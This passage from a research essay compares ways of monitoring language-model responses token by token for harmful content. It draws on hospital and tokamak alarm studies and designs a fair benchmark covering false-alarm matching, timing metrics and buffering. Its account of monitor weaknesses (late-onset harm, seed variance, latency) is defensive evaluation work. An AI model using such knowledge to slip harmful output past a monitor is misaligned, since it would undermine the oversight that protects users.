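The best hazard model beat the best classifier by 2.0 to 3.1 points. In predicting circulatory failure and ventilation, most of that lead came from giving more weight to imminent risk, which only the hazard model makes possible. Suppose two responses each have a 30 percent chance of turning harmful within 20 tokens, but the risk falls in the first five of those tokens for one response and in the last five for the other. A fixed-horizon classifier gives both the same score, but a hazard model distinguishes them by when the risk falls, so a monitor can stop the first response now and wait for more evidence about the second.

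The best hazard model in Yèche and colleagues' study caught more decompensation events than the classifier with smoothed labels and gave slightly earlier warning on average. With thresholds set so that 80 percent of alarms were right, the hazard model caught 59.9 percent of events, an average of 4.0 hours ahead, while the classifier caught 54.8 percent, an average of 3.7 hours ahead.

A similar comparison in nuclear fusion had the opposite result. In *Horizon-Aware Early Event Prediction for Tokamak Disruption Alarms*, Koshizuka and Yaguchi (2026) studied alarms for tokamaks, which confine hot plasma with magnetic fields. The plasma can collapse suddenly and damage the machine, and a warning is useful only if it comes at least 40 milliseconds before the collapse. Fixed-horizon classifiers beat two neural survival models on all three tokamaks tested. A survival model limited to the horizon,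 based on the hospital method, did not consistently improve results.

This doesn't show that hazards are the wrong target. The two survival models treated an experiment that ended normally as censored, so they predicted what would have happened if it had continued. The classifiers treated a normal ending as proof that no collapse could follow. That is the right approach for the alarm, and it matches how safe endings in a response are treated. Label smoothing alone also raised the classifier's F1 from 0.13 to 0.38 on one machine.

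The fusion study has two other lessons for text monitors. One classifier was trained only on whether each experiment ended in a collapse, much as some monitors are trained on response-level labels. On two of the machines, its successful alarms came a median of more than a second before the collapse, but its score often rose early in normal experiments too, which caused false alarms. The results also varied widely with the random seed. On one machine, the best method had F1 scores of 0.10, 0.44 and 0.61 with three seeds, although it ranked the experiments about equally well each time. Comparing two monitors on one run each could therefore easily make the worse one look better.

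Both studies compare ways of forecasting an event, but neither includes a classifier that detects whether the event has already begun, which is what most per-token monitors do. Their results suggest that a hazard model could improve on a fixed-horizon forecast by a few points if training goes well, but they don't show how much either forecast would improve on detection.

### What a fair test would look like

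A fair test would train three copies of the same network on activations from one layer of one language model, changing only the labels. The first copy would learn to predict whether harm has begun, the second the hazard, with all tokens after the onset removed, and the third whether harm begins within the next 20 tokens. Each copy should get the same amount of tuning and the same text before each decision, and should be run with several random seeds.

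The test also needs a baseline that uses only the prompt and the token position, to show how much of each monitor's performance comes from the prompt shortcut.

A comparison of these monitors should vary the stopping rule separately from the score. TRACE accumulates hazards and Kelp takes the highest score, so they differ in both. Testing each rule with each score would show whether a difference in timing comes from the forecast or from the accumulation.

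Researchers could build the dataset by sampling many responses to each prompt and keeping the prompts that produce both safe and harmful ones. No monitor should be active during sampling, so that every response runs to its natural end. At least two people should mark where harm begins in each harmful response, and all responses to a prompt should go together into either the training set or the test set. The test set needs many responses in which harm begins late, say after token 100, and researchers should report results for these separately. If such responses are too rare, researchers could add some constructed to turn harmful late, but the harm in these may be easier to detect.

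Each monitor's threshold should be set to stop the same share of complete safe responses, for example 1 percent. Matching the rates takes a large sample. With 1,000 safe responses, a monitor with a true rate of 1 percent would typically stop between 4 and 16 of them, so two monitors could appear matched when one has twice the false-alarm rate of the other. With 10,000, the range narrows to between 80 and 120. The rates should also match on safe answers to dangerous requests, because a monitor can stop many of these and still have a low overall rate if most of the sample is answers to harmless requests, such as cooking questions.

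Judging a monitor's timing requires more than one number. Suppose a 300-token response turns harmful at token 200, and the service withholds the token that triggers the alarm.

| Alarm at token | Delay | Harmful tokens shown | Harmless tokens lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −190 | 0 | 190 |
| 195 | −5 | 0 | 5 |
| 215 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Never | None | 101 | 0 |

If the first unsafe sentence ends at token 220, StreamGuard's test would count the first three alarms as equally good. An average delay would also be misleading, because one alarm that comes 190 tokens early cancels out 19 alarms that each come 10 tokens late. Evaluations should therefore report harmful tokens shown and harmless tokens lost separately. The count of harmful tokens has to include harmful responses that the monitor never flags, or a monitor could improve its score by catching only the easy cases.

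Computing time can add to the delay. Kavumba and colleagues measured 9.5 milliseconds per decision for their largest monitor, while Llama 3 8B took 9.8 milliseconds to write a token. That monitor can just keep up with Llama 3 8B, but it would fall behind a faster model. TRACE takes about 0.55 milliseconds per token.

Two statistical measures can show why one monitor does better than another. The first, time-dependent concordance, measures how well a monitor ranks responses at the same token. Each pair contains two responses that are harmless so far, one in which harm begins within the next 50 tokens and one that stays harmless over that stretch. Concordance is the share of pairs in which the monitor gives the first response the higher score, so guessing gives 0.5. If both responses answer the same prompt, the prompt-only baseline also gets exactly 0.5, and any higher concordance must come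 from the response itself.

The Brier score is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, here the chance of onset within 50 tokens. Because onsets are rare, the raw score is hard to interpret. If harm begins within 50 tokens for 2 percent of prefixes, a constant forecast of 2 percent has a Brier score of 0.0196, and a useful model might have 0.018. Reporting the improvement over the constant forecast, about 8 percent in this example, is clearer. A per-token classifier doesn't output this probability, so researchers would first have to convert its scores into 50-token risks using separate data.

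The test should also include a short buffer, because delaying the text is a simple alternative to forecasting. If a per-token classifier fires 15 tokens after the onset, a service that holds back the latest 20 tokens shows no harmful text. A hazard model would then be worth using only if it allowed a shorter buffer or caught responses that the classifier misses.
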